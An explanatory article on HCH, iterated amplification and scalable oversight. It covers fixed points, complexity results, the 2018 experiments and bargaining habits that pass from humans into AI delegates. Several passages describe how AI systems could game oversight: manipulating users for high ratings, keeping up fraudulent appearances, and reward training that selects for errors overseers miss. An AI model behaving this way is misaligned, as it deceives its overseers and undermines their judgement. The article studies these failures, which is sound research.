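# HCH and related schemes for amplifying human judgement, and the strategic problems they raise

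## Why does human judgement need amplifying, and where does strategy come in?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised scheme in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described it in 2016. Nobody could build it as described, but it serves as a model for several practical ways of training AI systems so that people can supervise, or speak through, machines more capable than themselves. HCH connects machine learning research on checking work that is too hard for the checker with research on bargains, promises and threats from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

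### Work too large for the person who must approve it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he published it as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each logical step. He told Hindustan Times, for *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, that a printout of the proof would be far too long for any human to check. He also acknowledged, in a footnote cited in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out.

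Somebody still had to judge whether the proof was right. The people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, did so within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they split the job into four parts, so that nobody had to follow the whole argument. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then checked the exported proof.

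That is close to the best case, because Lean can check proofs by machine, but even there the checking can go wrong. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found it nearly unreadable, and accepted it largely because the accompanying Lean code compiled. A month later, Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The result is probably still correct, since Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But the machine check was a bad reason to trust the 166 written pages. The Hindustan Times article also describes a 1,147-page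 proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, which OpenAI is withholding while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

Outside mathematics there is usually no checker. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, as Hindustan Times notes. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave other examples in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, including economic policy and the security of a large computer network. They called such tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's. One could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but a system learns very slowly from such infrequent feedback.

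The oversight problem is that an overseer may be worse at a task than the AI system doing it. The overseer is the human who, alone or with AI assistants, instructs the system or judges its work. Researchers often call the search for a remedy "scalable oversight", which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that could outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

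When an outcome is hard to judge, developers can train an AI system on something easier to measure. A company cannot readily tell whether its system benefits society in the long run, for example, but it can ask users whether they are satisfied. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained hard on such a proxy may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The proxy was only correlated with what people wanted, and heavy optimisation can break that correlation.

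### What the human in the loop does

Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person's judgement helps determine what it does. The phrase is loose enough that *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies it both to AI tools that a person controls and to AI agents that try to follow the preferences of human overseers. It therefore helps to ask what the person contributes, and when.

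One possibility is that the person supplies answers for the system to imitate. Someone labels thousands of photographs or steers a robot by remote control, and the system learns to behave as that person did, including their mistakes. The person's work is finished before anyone uses the system.

Alternatively, the system produces answers, the person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People can often recognise a good answer they could never have written, so scoring can produce better answers than imitation can. But it also rewards whatever looks good to the scorer, which is the source of the problem with satisfaction ratings.

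The system may also stop and ask a person before it acts, such as before it sends money or signs a contract. The person then judges a real case in its actual circumstances, but may have very little time and may know only what the system has put in its summary.

Designers mix these roles freely. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a design in which a model learns to imitate the answers of a human who has the model's help, and the same assisted human inspects the model at intervals as it changes. But mixing the roles does not remove the basic limit. Nobody can write out 17 million lines of proof as a demonstration. Someone who scores a plan they cannot follow is scoring how convincing it looks, and a person whom a system consults about such a plan has little basis for approving or refusing it.

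### Giving the human help

Amplification is the proposal to give the overseer help from AI. A human calls an AI assistant many times, so that together they answer better than either would alone. The human keeps whichever role the design assigns.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hundred-page design document and the question of what the largest risks are in carrying out the design. An overseer who has no time to read the document can ask the assistant narrower questions, such as what the design assumes about its suppliers or which parts have no backup. Each of those may split again into questions about smaller portions of the text, until the remaining ones concern single facts. She then reads the answers and decides what they imply about the largest risks. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones that people or models can answer separately, and whose answers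 someone can recombine. The check of the Riemann proof was split up in a similar way, but its parts went to people and programs that already had a good record, whereas the helper in amplification is a model still in training.

Running a crowd of assistants for every question is slow and expensive, so engineers train one fast model to reproduce the amplified group's answers, a step called distillation. The fast model can then become the assistant for the next round, and repeating amplification and distillation gives iterated amplification. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, the model begins by answering at random, so the human gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The human can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from these in turn. The process continues only as long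 as the human working with several copies of the model can do better than a single copy. If some important kind of problem can't be broken into smaller parts, the process stalls on that kind of problem.

Early evidence suggests that people can benefit from the help of an unreliable AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* proposes testing on tasks that human specialists can do but that ordinary people and current AI systems cannot, so that the specialists can supply the answer key. In a first trial, in 2022, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and time-limited questions about long passages. With its help, they did substantially better than the assistant did alone or than they did unaided. The paper calls plain chat a trivial baseline. Each person talked to a single model about questions with known answers, which is very different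 from having a tree of assistants work on a problem whose answer no specialist can check.

Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that no outside measure defines a good answer for the system. The standard is implicit in how the human chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. They intend this, because the model is supposed to learn the human's goal as it becomes competent. But besides goals, people have tempers, a sense of fairness, and habits of giving way or standing firm, and these show most clearly when somebody else wants something different.

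### Two drivers in a narrow lane

Two cars meet in a lane too narrow for them to pass. Each has a wider spot behind it, so either driver could reverse and let the other through.

In game theory, the drivers are called players. A payoff is how good or bad an outcome is for a player, counting everything, including lost time and injured pride. The driver who reverses loses a little. If both refuse, they stay stuck, which is the worst outcome for each.

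A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a choice for every player such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. If she reverses while he waits, that is an equilibrium, because he has no reason to move and she would only block the lane by stopping. If he reverses while she waits, that is an equilibrium too. Nothing in the situation favours one over the other, so each driver may wait for the other to reverse, and neither car moves.

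Now he switches off the engine and throws his keys into the hedge. He has made a credible commitment, which means he has bound himself to a future action and others have reason to believe he will keep to it. She can see that he can no longer reverse, so her best remaining choice is to reverse herself. Clifton makes the point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws out the steering wheel in full view of the other. Whoever commits first gains the advantage, so both have reason to hurry, but if both throw away their keys, they are both stuck. The tactic also works only if the other driver sees it, so he gains nothing if she is looking at her phone when he throws the keys.

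He might threaten her instead, shouting that he will drive into her bumper unless she backs up. A threat here is an announcement that one will do something harmful to both another person and oneself unless a demand is met. Once she has refused, ramming her car would damage his own and get him no further down the lane, so a cool-headed man would not do it, and a woman who thought he was cool-headed would not move. The threat works if he has somehow bound himself to carry it out, or if he looks angry enough to do it. Carrying it out leaves both of them worse off, and as Clifton points out, people who carry out threats also risk retaliation and legal action.

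The drivers could have tossed a coin to decide who would give way. Clifton gives a similar example in which two countries dispute a territory and agree on each side's chance of winning a war. They could award the territory by a lottery with those odds and avoid the losses of fighting. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Clifton explains why even rational opponents may fail to settle. One side may be unable to promise convincingly that it will honour the deal, or each side may have private information about its own strength or determination and an incentive to exaggerate it. Some drivers would also rather stay stuck than give way to someone who shouts at them.

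### When human habits go into the machine

Suppose she buys a self-driving car whose makers trained it on her answers to many questions about what to do on the road. She is now a principal, the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts or bargains. The car is her delegate, the AI system that acts for her.

If her answers show her backing down whenever somebody shouts, the car will tend to back down too, and anyone who discovers this can get past it by shouting. The car may instead stand in the lane all evening with her children in the back if her answers show her refusing on principle. Either way, the car picks up a policy from her answers that she never chose for it. Had the makers relied on her scores, the car would have learned which concessions she approves of when she looks back on them at home. And if it phones her from the lane to ask what to do, she has to face the threat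 herself, at a distance and in a hurry.

Human strategic behaviour matters to HCH and the schemes modelled on it because a system whose conduct is built from human answers inherits the ways people bargain and respond to threats. People do not bargain as the theory of rational players predicts. In laboratory games, for instance, many turn down a share of money they consider unfair, although refusing leaves them with nothing. Such habits do little damage in a private quarrel, but they could do a great deal if the delegates control armies or much of an economy.

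The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict involving advanced AI, made the link explicit in a research agenda by Clifton, published in January 2020. The agenda's section on humans in the loop includes iterated amplification among the relevant proposals. Clifton warns that such systems may make decisions through a messy mix of habits that models of rational choice describe poorly. Clifton therefore calls for more work in behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play strategic games, and especially on how people play them with AI systems.

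Reasoning alone cannot answer one of the agenda's questions, which is how much of a person's bargaining style survives the training. Christiano and colleagues expect a trained model to reach its answers in a very different way from the human, so it may copy her style only loosely. Amplification could also improve on the original. With a hundred assistants, an afternoon to think and nobody shouting at her, a woman might deal with the man in the lane far better than she would from her car. But because the assistants learned from her, they might all advise her to reverse.

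## What exactly is HCH?

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each of Hugh's questions exactly as Hugh would if he were asked it and could consult the same machine. The name is also recursive, because "HCH" stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

This definition requires the machine to be faithful to Hugh, not to be right. If Hugh believes that whales are fish, and no question he would think to ask could correct him, the machine will tell him that whales are fish. But it can still give better answers than Hugh would give alone, because it imitates what he would say with help.

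### One question, three levels

Suppose someone asks Hugh for 351 × 5,019. Hugh can add and multiply by a single digit, but he can't do long multiplication, so he asks the machine for 300 × 5,019 and 51 × 5,019. The multiplication problem comes from *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* by Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on splitting up questions.

The machine's reply to the first of these is whatever a second Hugh would say if he received only the question "What is 300 × 5,019?" and knew nothing of the original problem. The second Hugh asks his own machine for 3 × 5,019, which a third Hugh works out unaided as 15,057. The second Hugh adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. Another Hugh on the second level receives 51 × 5,019. He asks his machine for 50 × 5,019, gets 250,950, adds 5,019 and returns 255,969. The original Hugh adds the two results and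 answers 1,761,669.

This can be drawn as a tree, with the original Hugh at the top and a branch for every question. Questions travel down the tree and answers travel back up. Each Hugh sees only the question he received and the answers to the questions he asked.

Hughs on different branches can't communicate, so they may repeat each other's work. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver described how the tree might try to prove a mathematical conjecture. Hugh decides that he could prove it from three lemmas, or intermediate results, and gives each lemma to a copy, who looks for smaller lemmas from which to prove it. Copies in different parts of the tree might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

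In the ideal version, Hugh's clock also stops while he waits, so answers reach him instantly. Otherwise all the work below him would have to fit into his own time limit, which Ought sets at fifteen minutes per person. Christiano's definition does not fix how long each Hugh may think, so Rafael Harth, another reader of the post, called HCH a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and time limit.

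### Where the questions stop

A third reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process ever ends. If Hugh responds to a question by typing it straight into the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will every copy after that, so the question is passed on for ever without anyone working on it.

The remedy is to have Hugh answer what he can by himself and otherwise pass on only questions smaller than the one he received. "Smaller" can mean anything, as long as no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever. Logicians call questions that obey such a rule well-founded. In the multiplication example, the first number shrinks at every step, from 351 to 300 to 3, and a positive whole number cannot keep shrinking indefinitely.

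Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, which develops much the same idea under another name, gives a more impressive example. Hugh wants to know whether White can force a win from some chess position. He lists White's legal moves and asks, for each one, whether White wins from the resulting position with Black to play. If any answer is yes, White wins. The copies below him work through Black's replies in a similar way, and a copy given a position that is already checkmate reports it. A person who knew little more than the rules could judge every position perfectly by this method.

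Chess also shows how easily someone can break the rule by accident. Positions can recur, so a careless Hugh may make his verdict on one position depend on a second position, whose verdict depends on the first. Vaniver suggested that each Hugh send the list of questions above him along with his question, so that copies further down can spot a circle. They could also reply that they had made no progress.

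Kennaway was still unimpressed. He wrote that under this rule Hugh gets only the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That is roughly true of a Hugh who has unlimited time and keeps perfect notes. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a real Hugh could work through only a tiny fraction of the lines of play in chess in his lifetime.

### Many machines fit the definition

When Hugh ignores the rule, the definition may no longer pick out a single machine. Write J for the machine's behaviour, meaning the answer it gives to every possible question, and R[J] for Hugh's behaviour when he can consult a machine that behaves like J. The definition of HCH then amounts to

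J = R[J].

A J that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of R, meaning that R leaves it unchanged. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees at least one fixed point if the machine may answer at random. Without randomness, there may be no fixed point. Suppose somebody asks Hugh, "Will the machine answer this question with a no?", and he consults the machine and reports truthfully. If it answers no, he answers yes, and vice versa, so neither answer matches his. A machine that answers yes half the time does match, because Hugh then answers yes half the time too.

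But there may be many fixed points. Suppose Hugh has forgotten the capital of Peru, so he types the question into the machine and repeats its answer. A machine that answers "Lima" fits the definition, but so does one that answers "Quito", since Hugh would then say Quito too.

A reader of the 2018 post, cousin_it, raised the worse possibility of a "universal answer", a text so persuasive that anyone who reads it replies with the same text, whatever the question. A machine that gave this answer to every question would perfectly imitate a Hugh who had consulted it. The same reader also wondered whether a practical approximation of HCH would reach the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a whole class of solutions when the questions aren't well-founded. He replied that anyone worried about a bad solution would have to do some work to rule it out, and that he wouldn't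 count on a method "magically finding the answer".

He had discussed the same danger in the earlier essay, where he called the text a virus. He thought the extreme case unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply to them with a virus, and because no such text may exist. He worried more about milder versions, and he described one shortcut as dangerous. Say Hugh is looking for the best design for a bridge. He finds a decent one, then asks the machine his original question and adopts its suggestion if he likes it better than his own. As long as Hugh has some chance of hitting on any given design himself, this procedure can settle only on the one he would prefer to all the others. That works well if Hugh is a perfect judge of bridges, but if some text about bridges can fool him, the procedure may settle on that text instead.

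Christiano hoped that Hugh could check each step of his own reasoning closely enough to catch such failures, and recommended well-founded questions in case Hugh couldn't. The rule leaves exactly one solution. Hugh answers the smallest questions without the machine, those answers determine the answers to the next smallest questions, and so on up to the top. A universal answer could then no longer sustain itself in a circle, because some Hugh would have to write it before reading it. He might still come across something misleading while searching through a huge number of candidates, so the rule does not settle whether the people inside the scheme are safe from manipulation.

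### Versions that someone could build

Nobody has a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly. Christiano therefore also defined three versions that use imperfect tools.

The first definition uses a prediction algorithm, P. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Suppose a human, Hugh, sits at a computer that runs P. Whenever he asks a question, P predicts how he would answer it if he were sitting at the same computer.

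In max-HCHᴬ, Hugh scores answers instead of writing them. A is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A gives the answer it predicts Hugh will rate most highly, and Hugh can consult max-HCHᴬ while rating it.

HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ replaces the algorithm with traders, who bet on how a human will answer a question. The human can look at the market's estimates for other questions before answering. The output is the market's estimate for the original question.

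HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH, though the two are easy to confuse. To produce HCHᴾ, P predicts what the real Hugh would say with the help of an imperfect assistant. To predict HCH, P would have to predict what the ideal tree would say, with a perfect copy of Hugh at every branch. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to give worse predictions. But an engineer can record Hugh's reply and use it to correct P, whereas no one will ever see a reply from the ideal tree. An earlier version of *Humans consulting HCH* makes the same distinction for max-HCHᴬ. A system that maximised HCH's own score would be much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can supply those scores, so the usual training methods cannot be applied.

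Hugh need not be present for every question either. In the procedure Christiano sketches in *Implementing our considered judgment*, the predictor answers alone 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases the program also picks a training question, Hugh answers it with the predictor's help, and his answer goes into a log from which the predictor learns. If the program picked training questions at random from all possible strings of text, nearly all would be gibberish, and a predictor could get 99.999 per cent of them right while failing on every meaningful question. Christiano's solution was to have the predictor also learn which questions come up while it and Hugh answer other questions, and to draw the training questions from those.

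None of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside it, and it is less clear whether they can be as capable. Christiano's hunch was that max-HCHᴬ probably can be and that the other two probably can't. He gave no argument, but the hunch fits the general advantage of scoring over imitation, since Hugh can approve an answer he couldn't have written. Christiano also saw a conflict between making such a system capable and keeping it true to Hugh's judgement. The more guarded Hugh is, the less he gets out of the machine, but what he gets is more likely to reflect his interests.

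### A billion days of work

In Christiano's ideal version, the tree has no size limit. Ought treats HCH as the limiting case of a scheme that caps how many times people may call on one another. In that scheme, each person has a budget of calls and decides how much of it to pass on with each question. The copy who receives the question reports how many calls he used, and only those come off the asker's budget. The Hugh multiplying 351 by 5,019 might give each of his two questions a budget of three calls and get most of them back.

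How much could a limited tree do? The reader cousin_it proposed some definite numbers. Each person thinks for one day and may ask ten questions of the level below, and there are ten levels in all. The first level has one person, the second has ten, the third a hundred, and the tenth a billion. Altogether the tree holds

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about three million years of work. Nine-tenths of it happens on the bottom level, among people who have nobody left to ask.

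Christiano guessed that a tree of about this size could get from "no calculus to general relativity". He added that this depended on the human and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. He also wanted to strengthen the scheme by letting people refer to material without copying it out. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked Christiano how he had arrived at his guess and how the people on each level would typically spend their day.

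That is a serious objection even with three million years of total work, because each person in the tree gets only one day on a problem. A physicist spends years learning mathematics before she can tell which questions about gravity are worth asking, and she remembers what she has learned from one day to the next. In the tree, one Hugh can pass on what he has learned only in writing, and the next must read, understand and use it within his own day. Christiano's guess therefore depends on whether people can do deep intellectual work in pieces that small.

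### Follow-up questions and pointers

The scheme described so far is what many writers now call weak HCH. Hugh sends a question to a copy of himself in plain text, the copy replies in plain text, and the exchange ends. If the answer is unclear, Hugh can only send a new question to a new copy, who knows nothing about the earlier exchange.

Strong HCH removes two of these limits. Hugh can continue a conversation with the same copy, and messages can contain pointers, which are short labels that refer to things such as documents or other copies.

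Ought explains pointers with the example of sorting a list of a million items. In weak HCH the task fails because the list won't fit into a message that Hugh could read in fifteen minutes. With pointers, he receives a label for the list, which he can open to look at a few items or pass on unopened with the instruction to sort the first half. In the multiplication example, he could ask a copy for the product of "#1" and "#2", and the copy might decide how to split up the work before looking at either number.

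Pointers to other copies let Hugh have longer conversations with them. When he sends a message to a fresh copy, he gets back an answer and a pointer to that copy as he is after the exchange. Hugh can use this pointer to continue the conversation, or use an earlier one to try a different question on a copy who has not yet heard the first. Ought credits this idea to Christiano's *Strong HCH*. Nobody can rewind a real person, so Ought suggests giving each new message to a different worker, who reads the previous worker's notes.

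These additions partly address cousin_it's objection. Some copies could write a calculus textbook, and others could use a label to look up the page they need without including the whole book in their messages. But each reader still has only a day to work.

### What each version could compute

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, examined how much the additions gain in principle. He compared HCH and several related schemes by the classes of problems they can solve, which is a standard way to compare methods in computer science. His results depend on strong assumptions. He replaces the human with a program that can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those solvable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. He also assumes that training has worked perfectly, so that the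 model answers exactly as this "human" would with the model's help. A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes all the answers correct.

A model that copies the human without any consultation reaches P. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, which limits the computer's memory but allows the computation to take far longer. In the proof, the Hughs simulate a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, which has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. The first Hugh writes down the whole tape and the state. Each later Hugh carries out one step and sends the updated description to the next. When the machine halts, the Hughs pass the answer back up the chain. Each Hugh's task is easy, but the entire tape has to fit into a message, which limits the memory.

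Later in 2020 Hubinger got past that limit in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. Such a computation may fill an exponentially long tape, which is too long to send in a message, but Hugh can ask about a single square, such as which symbol lies 40 squares from the head after step 1,000,000. A copy answers by asking for a few facts about step 999,999. The questions stay short because even an enormous number can be written in few digits. The questioning ends because the step number falls by one each time and every Hugh knows what the tape looks like at step zero.

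Strong HCH reaches the class R, which contains every yes-or-no problem that some program can always answer correctly in a finite time. Each Hugh now accesses the tape through pointers, so he can carry out his step without copying it, however long it is. Ought makes the same point less formally: people who can ask each other questions and use pointers can carry out any computation. Hubinger proves only lower bounds on what each scheme can reach, so weak HCH may go beyond EXP. He adds that he isn't a complexity theorist.

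Readers of Hubinger's first post disagreed about what this means for real systems. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no real system will behave like the perfectly trained model in the proofs. The existing arguments for the safety of these schemes also concern the perfectly trained model, so they would establish nothing about a real one. The reply was that real models won't be perfect, but it is still useful to know what would happen if they were, much as an engineer has more confidence in a learning method that provably works under ideal conditions.

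People also differ from the program that replaces them. One participant in that discussion observed that he can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is intractable in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with problem size, whereas a person runs out of time and attention. People also make systematic mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists as an open problem whether a version of debate, a related scheme in which AI systems argue before a judge, can block questions that exploit those mistakes.

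### Three ways to read HCH

People talk past each other about HCH because they use it for different purposes, and evidence that matters for one purpose can be irrelevant to another.

Christiano introduced HCH as a definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what they would think about a question if they could reflect on it as long and as carefully as they liked. He considered it the best precise definition available, though one with plenty of problems. The equation J = R[J] fits this reading because it means that further reflection with the machine's help would leave Hugh's answers unchanged. The test of the definition is whether it matches what people mean by good judgement. *Implementing our considered judgment* raises the case of a four-year-old, whose views on political economy would not improve however many copies of the child took part. Adults might be in the same position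 without seeing it, but Christiano thinks there is a good chance that they aren't, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it. A different doubt is that an altruistic Hugh, asked about a film, might decide that a cure for cancer would do the world more good and reply with that instead of his enlightened judgement about the film.

HCH can also serve as a blueprint, more detailed than a definition but less detailed than a design that engineers could train. People who read it this way take for granted that HCH would be a good thing to have, and ask how close a real system could come and what that would take. The three buildable versions and the guess about general relativity fit this reading, as do experiments on splitting up hard questions and iterated amplification as a method of training. If such experiments went badly, they would show that people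 can't get much out of the scheme in practice, but HCH could still be a good definition of judgement.

The results about EXP and R treat HCH as a model of computation, in which any program that follows instructions can play the part of Hugh. They lend little support to the guess about general relativity, because in the proofs someone already has an algorithm and hands it out one step at a time, and nobody had one for discovering general relativity. The proofs also don't depend on Hugh's character, which matters a great deal when HCH is a definition or a blueprint, because a Hugh who gives in whenever someone threatens him will consult advisers who do the same.

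## How could HCH be turned into a trained system?

Nobody can run a tree of a billion Hughs for every question. Iterated amplification avoids this by running only the top of the tree, where Hugh works with a model instead of the copies below him.

Let H be Hugh and Xₜ the model after t rounds of training. Amplify(H, X) is Hugh working with several copies of X, and Distill turns that slow group into one fast model. The whole algorithm is then

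X₀ = a model that answers at random

Xₜ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₜ)), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Hugh is the same person in every round, and only his assistants get better. This is easy to misread in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, where the group of Hugh and his assistants replaces Hugh as overseer after the first round. One reader concluded that the group would then get assistants of its own, as Hugh had, and another reader corrected him.

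### Two rounds on one puzzle

Here is a small version of a puzzle that Christiano and colleagues used. There are eight numbered boxes, and each contains a slip with the number of the box to open next:

1→4, 2→7, 3→8, 4→2, 5→6, 6→1, 7→3, 8→5.

Each question gives a starting box and a number of steps, and the answer is the box reached by following the slips for that many steps. The model has access to all the slips at once, while Hugh sees only what is in the boxes he opens, and he will open at most three per question.

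In round one the model answers at random, so Hugh ignores it. He can still answer any question about two or three steps by opening the boxes himself. For example, two steps from box 1 take him to box 4 and then to box 2. After training on many such answers, X₁ can answer these questions immediately.

In round two, somebody asks where four steps from box 1 lead. Hugh asks X₁ for two steps from box 1 and gets box 2, then asks for two steps from box 2 and gets box 3. He answers "3" without opening a box. For seven steps, he asks X₁ for three steps from box 1, which lead to box 7, and three from box 7, which lead to box 5. He opens box 5 and finds a 6. X₂ learns from these answers and can handle up to seven steps. The third round would reach fifteen steps, the fourth thirty-one and the fifth sixty-three, though Hugh never does more work on a question than he did at the start.

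### Why the limit would be HCH

The definition of HCH was J = R[J], and Amplify(H, X) is the same thing as R[X], Hugh's behaviour when he can consult X. So if distillation is perfect, each round just applies R again:

Xₜ₊₁ = R[Xₜ].

If the model ever stops changing, then Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ, and the model satisfies the definition of HCH.

If Hugh passes on only smaller questions, the model must eventually match HCH. Suppose that Xₜ agrees with HCH on every question that needs at most t levels of people. When Hugh gets a question that needs t + 1 levels, he asks Xₜ only questions that need t or fewer, so he receives the same answers HCH would have given him and replies as HCH would. Xₜ₊₁ therefore agrees with HCH on questions that need up to t + 1 levels. One reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculated that if Hugh has two assistants, the model after n rounds is imitating a group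 of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which passes a million at the twentieth round.

Without that rule, the process can get stuck on whatever answer X₀ happened to output for the capital of Peru, or alternate forever between yes and no on the question about the machine's own answer.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, follows the same pattern. It has a network that guesses good moves and a slow search that uses those guesses to look ahead. The search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network is trained to predict what the search will choose, and the next search starts from better guesses. Training settles when searching no longer changes the network's guesses. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, iterated amplification has only Hugh's judgement to go by.

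### What has to hold in every round

Distillation introduces errors in practice. If X₁ gets 99 per cent of its answers right and each question in the next round needs two of those answers, the group will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If later models copy the group exactly and nothing corrects the mistakes, accuracy is below 73 per cent after five such doublings. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments. The model was always a little less accurate than the group it imitated, and the group was a little less accurate at each level than the model had been at the level below.

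The training questions also have to cover the smaller questions that Hugh asks while working out an answer, which is why Christiano's earlier procedure included them in training. In the experiments, the researchers could choose a suitable set of questions in advance, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to build that set.

The third condition is that no round loses any of what Hugh cares about. Either distillation or amplification could cause such a loss. Distillation might produce a model that gives Hugh's answers on the training questions but pursues a different goal elsewhere. Amplification might fail even if the assistants are faithful. Suppose Hugh wants to know what to do for a client, and asks one copy to write down the client's values and another to find the plan that best fits that list. Each does its job well, but the group ends up optimising hard for a list that only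 roughly captures the client's values. The argument for safety is an induction, so both steps must be sound in every round. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* adds that some people must be able to keep improving their work through delegation without reaching a limit.

That post also assumes that the first model is nearly as good as Hugh, to make the example easier to follow. Commenters pointed out that this is misleading. The early models can be far worse than Hugh, as X₀ and X₁ were with the boxes.

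### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles. One was the box puzzle, with 64 boxes. Another was to find the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links. The others involved working through chains of definitions, finding the label that belongs to a connected group of points, and adding up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern.

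A hand-coded algorithm, rather than a person, played the role of Hugh and split each question by a fixed rule. OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, said at the time that using a real person would introduce complications and that it planned to use one later.

The researchers also replaced the separate rounds with four processes that ran at the same time. In the first, the stand-in answered a sample of questions with the main model's help, and the program recorded every decision the stand-in made. In the second, another model, H′, learned from these records to imitate the stand-in. In the third, H′ took the stand-in's place and answered many more questions with the main model's help. In the fourth, the main model learned from those answers.

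H′ matters because it saves human time, which would be the scarce resource. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which is easier than answering the questions directly. The stand-in had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries depending on the task, with the fewest for the chains of definitions and the most for the shortest routes, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

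The models learned all five puzzles. Amplification took modestly more training steps than training on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. This is a good result because the amplified model was never given the correct answers to the hard questions. It also settles the worry that training might never converge, since the model learns from a group containing copies of itself and its training target therefore changes as it learns.

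In the shortest-route puzzle, the stand-in used a shortcut that Christiano had called dangerous in the example of Hugh designing a bridge. When asked for the first stop on the way from one point to another, it put the same question to the model, compared the model's suggestion with an alternative, and kept whichever was closer to the destination. This worked even though it broke the rule about smaller questions. But the stand-in could check for certain whether two points were linked, and the suggestions were only points in a network, which could not mislead it by being persuasive.

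Every puzzle in the experiments had a known method of decomposition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments therefore did not show whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way people would do it.

### Copying the group or pleasing it

In those experiments the model learned by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reward instead, with the amplified group scoring answers and the model trained to produce answers that score highly. The idealised form of this reward-based training is max-HCH, from the previous section.

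The argument for reward is that imitation can fail once the group becomes more capable than the model. A weak chess player who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice will lose the piece and then the game, because he can't find the moves that were supposed to follow. He would do better with duller moves that he can handle, but he can't learn them by copying the grandmaster, who never plays them. A coach who scored his games could lead him to those moves.

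Training now rewards anything that raises the score, even if it makes the answer worse. In the example of the hundred-page design document, suppose the group is scoring answers about the largest risk. One answer is that the pump supplier may fail, and that it is unclear whether there is a backup because pages 40 and 71 disagree. The group gives it seven out of ten. A second answer is that the supplier is the largest risk but page 71 provides a backup. An assistant opens page 71 and finds the backup, but nobody thinks to ask about page 88, which shows that the backup contract expires before construction begins. The group gives the second answer nine because it is clear, confident and apparently verified.

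Training then makes answers like the second one more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The model tries many answers, and those with errors the group misses keep their high scores. An imitator would also sometimes give the wrong answer, because the group itself would sometimes overlook page 88, but it would do so only about as often as the group does. Reward training, by contrast, selects for such mistakes.

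The defence is to make the group better informed than the model, so that someone asks about page 88. But the group's extra knowledge comes from copies of an earlier model, and it is hard to be sure that those copies know everything the new model has learned in training.

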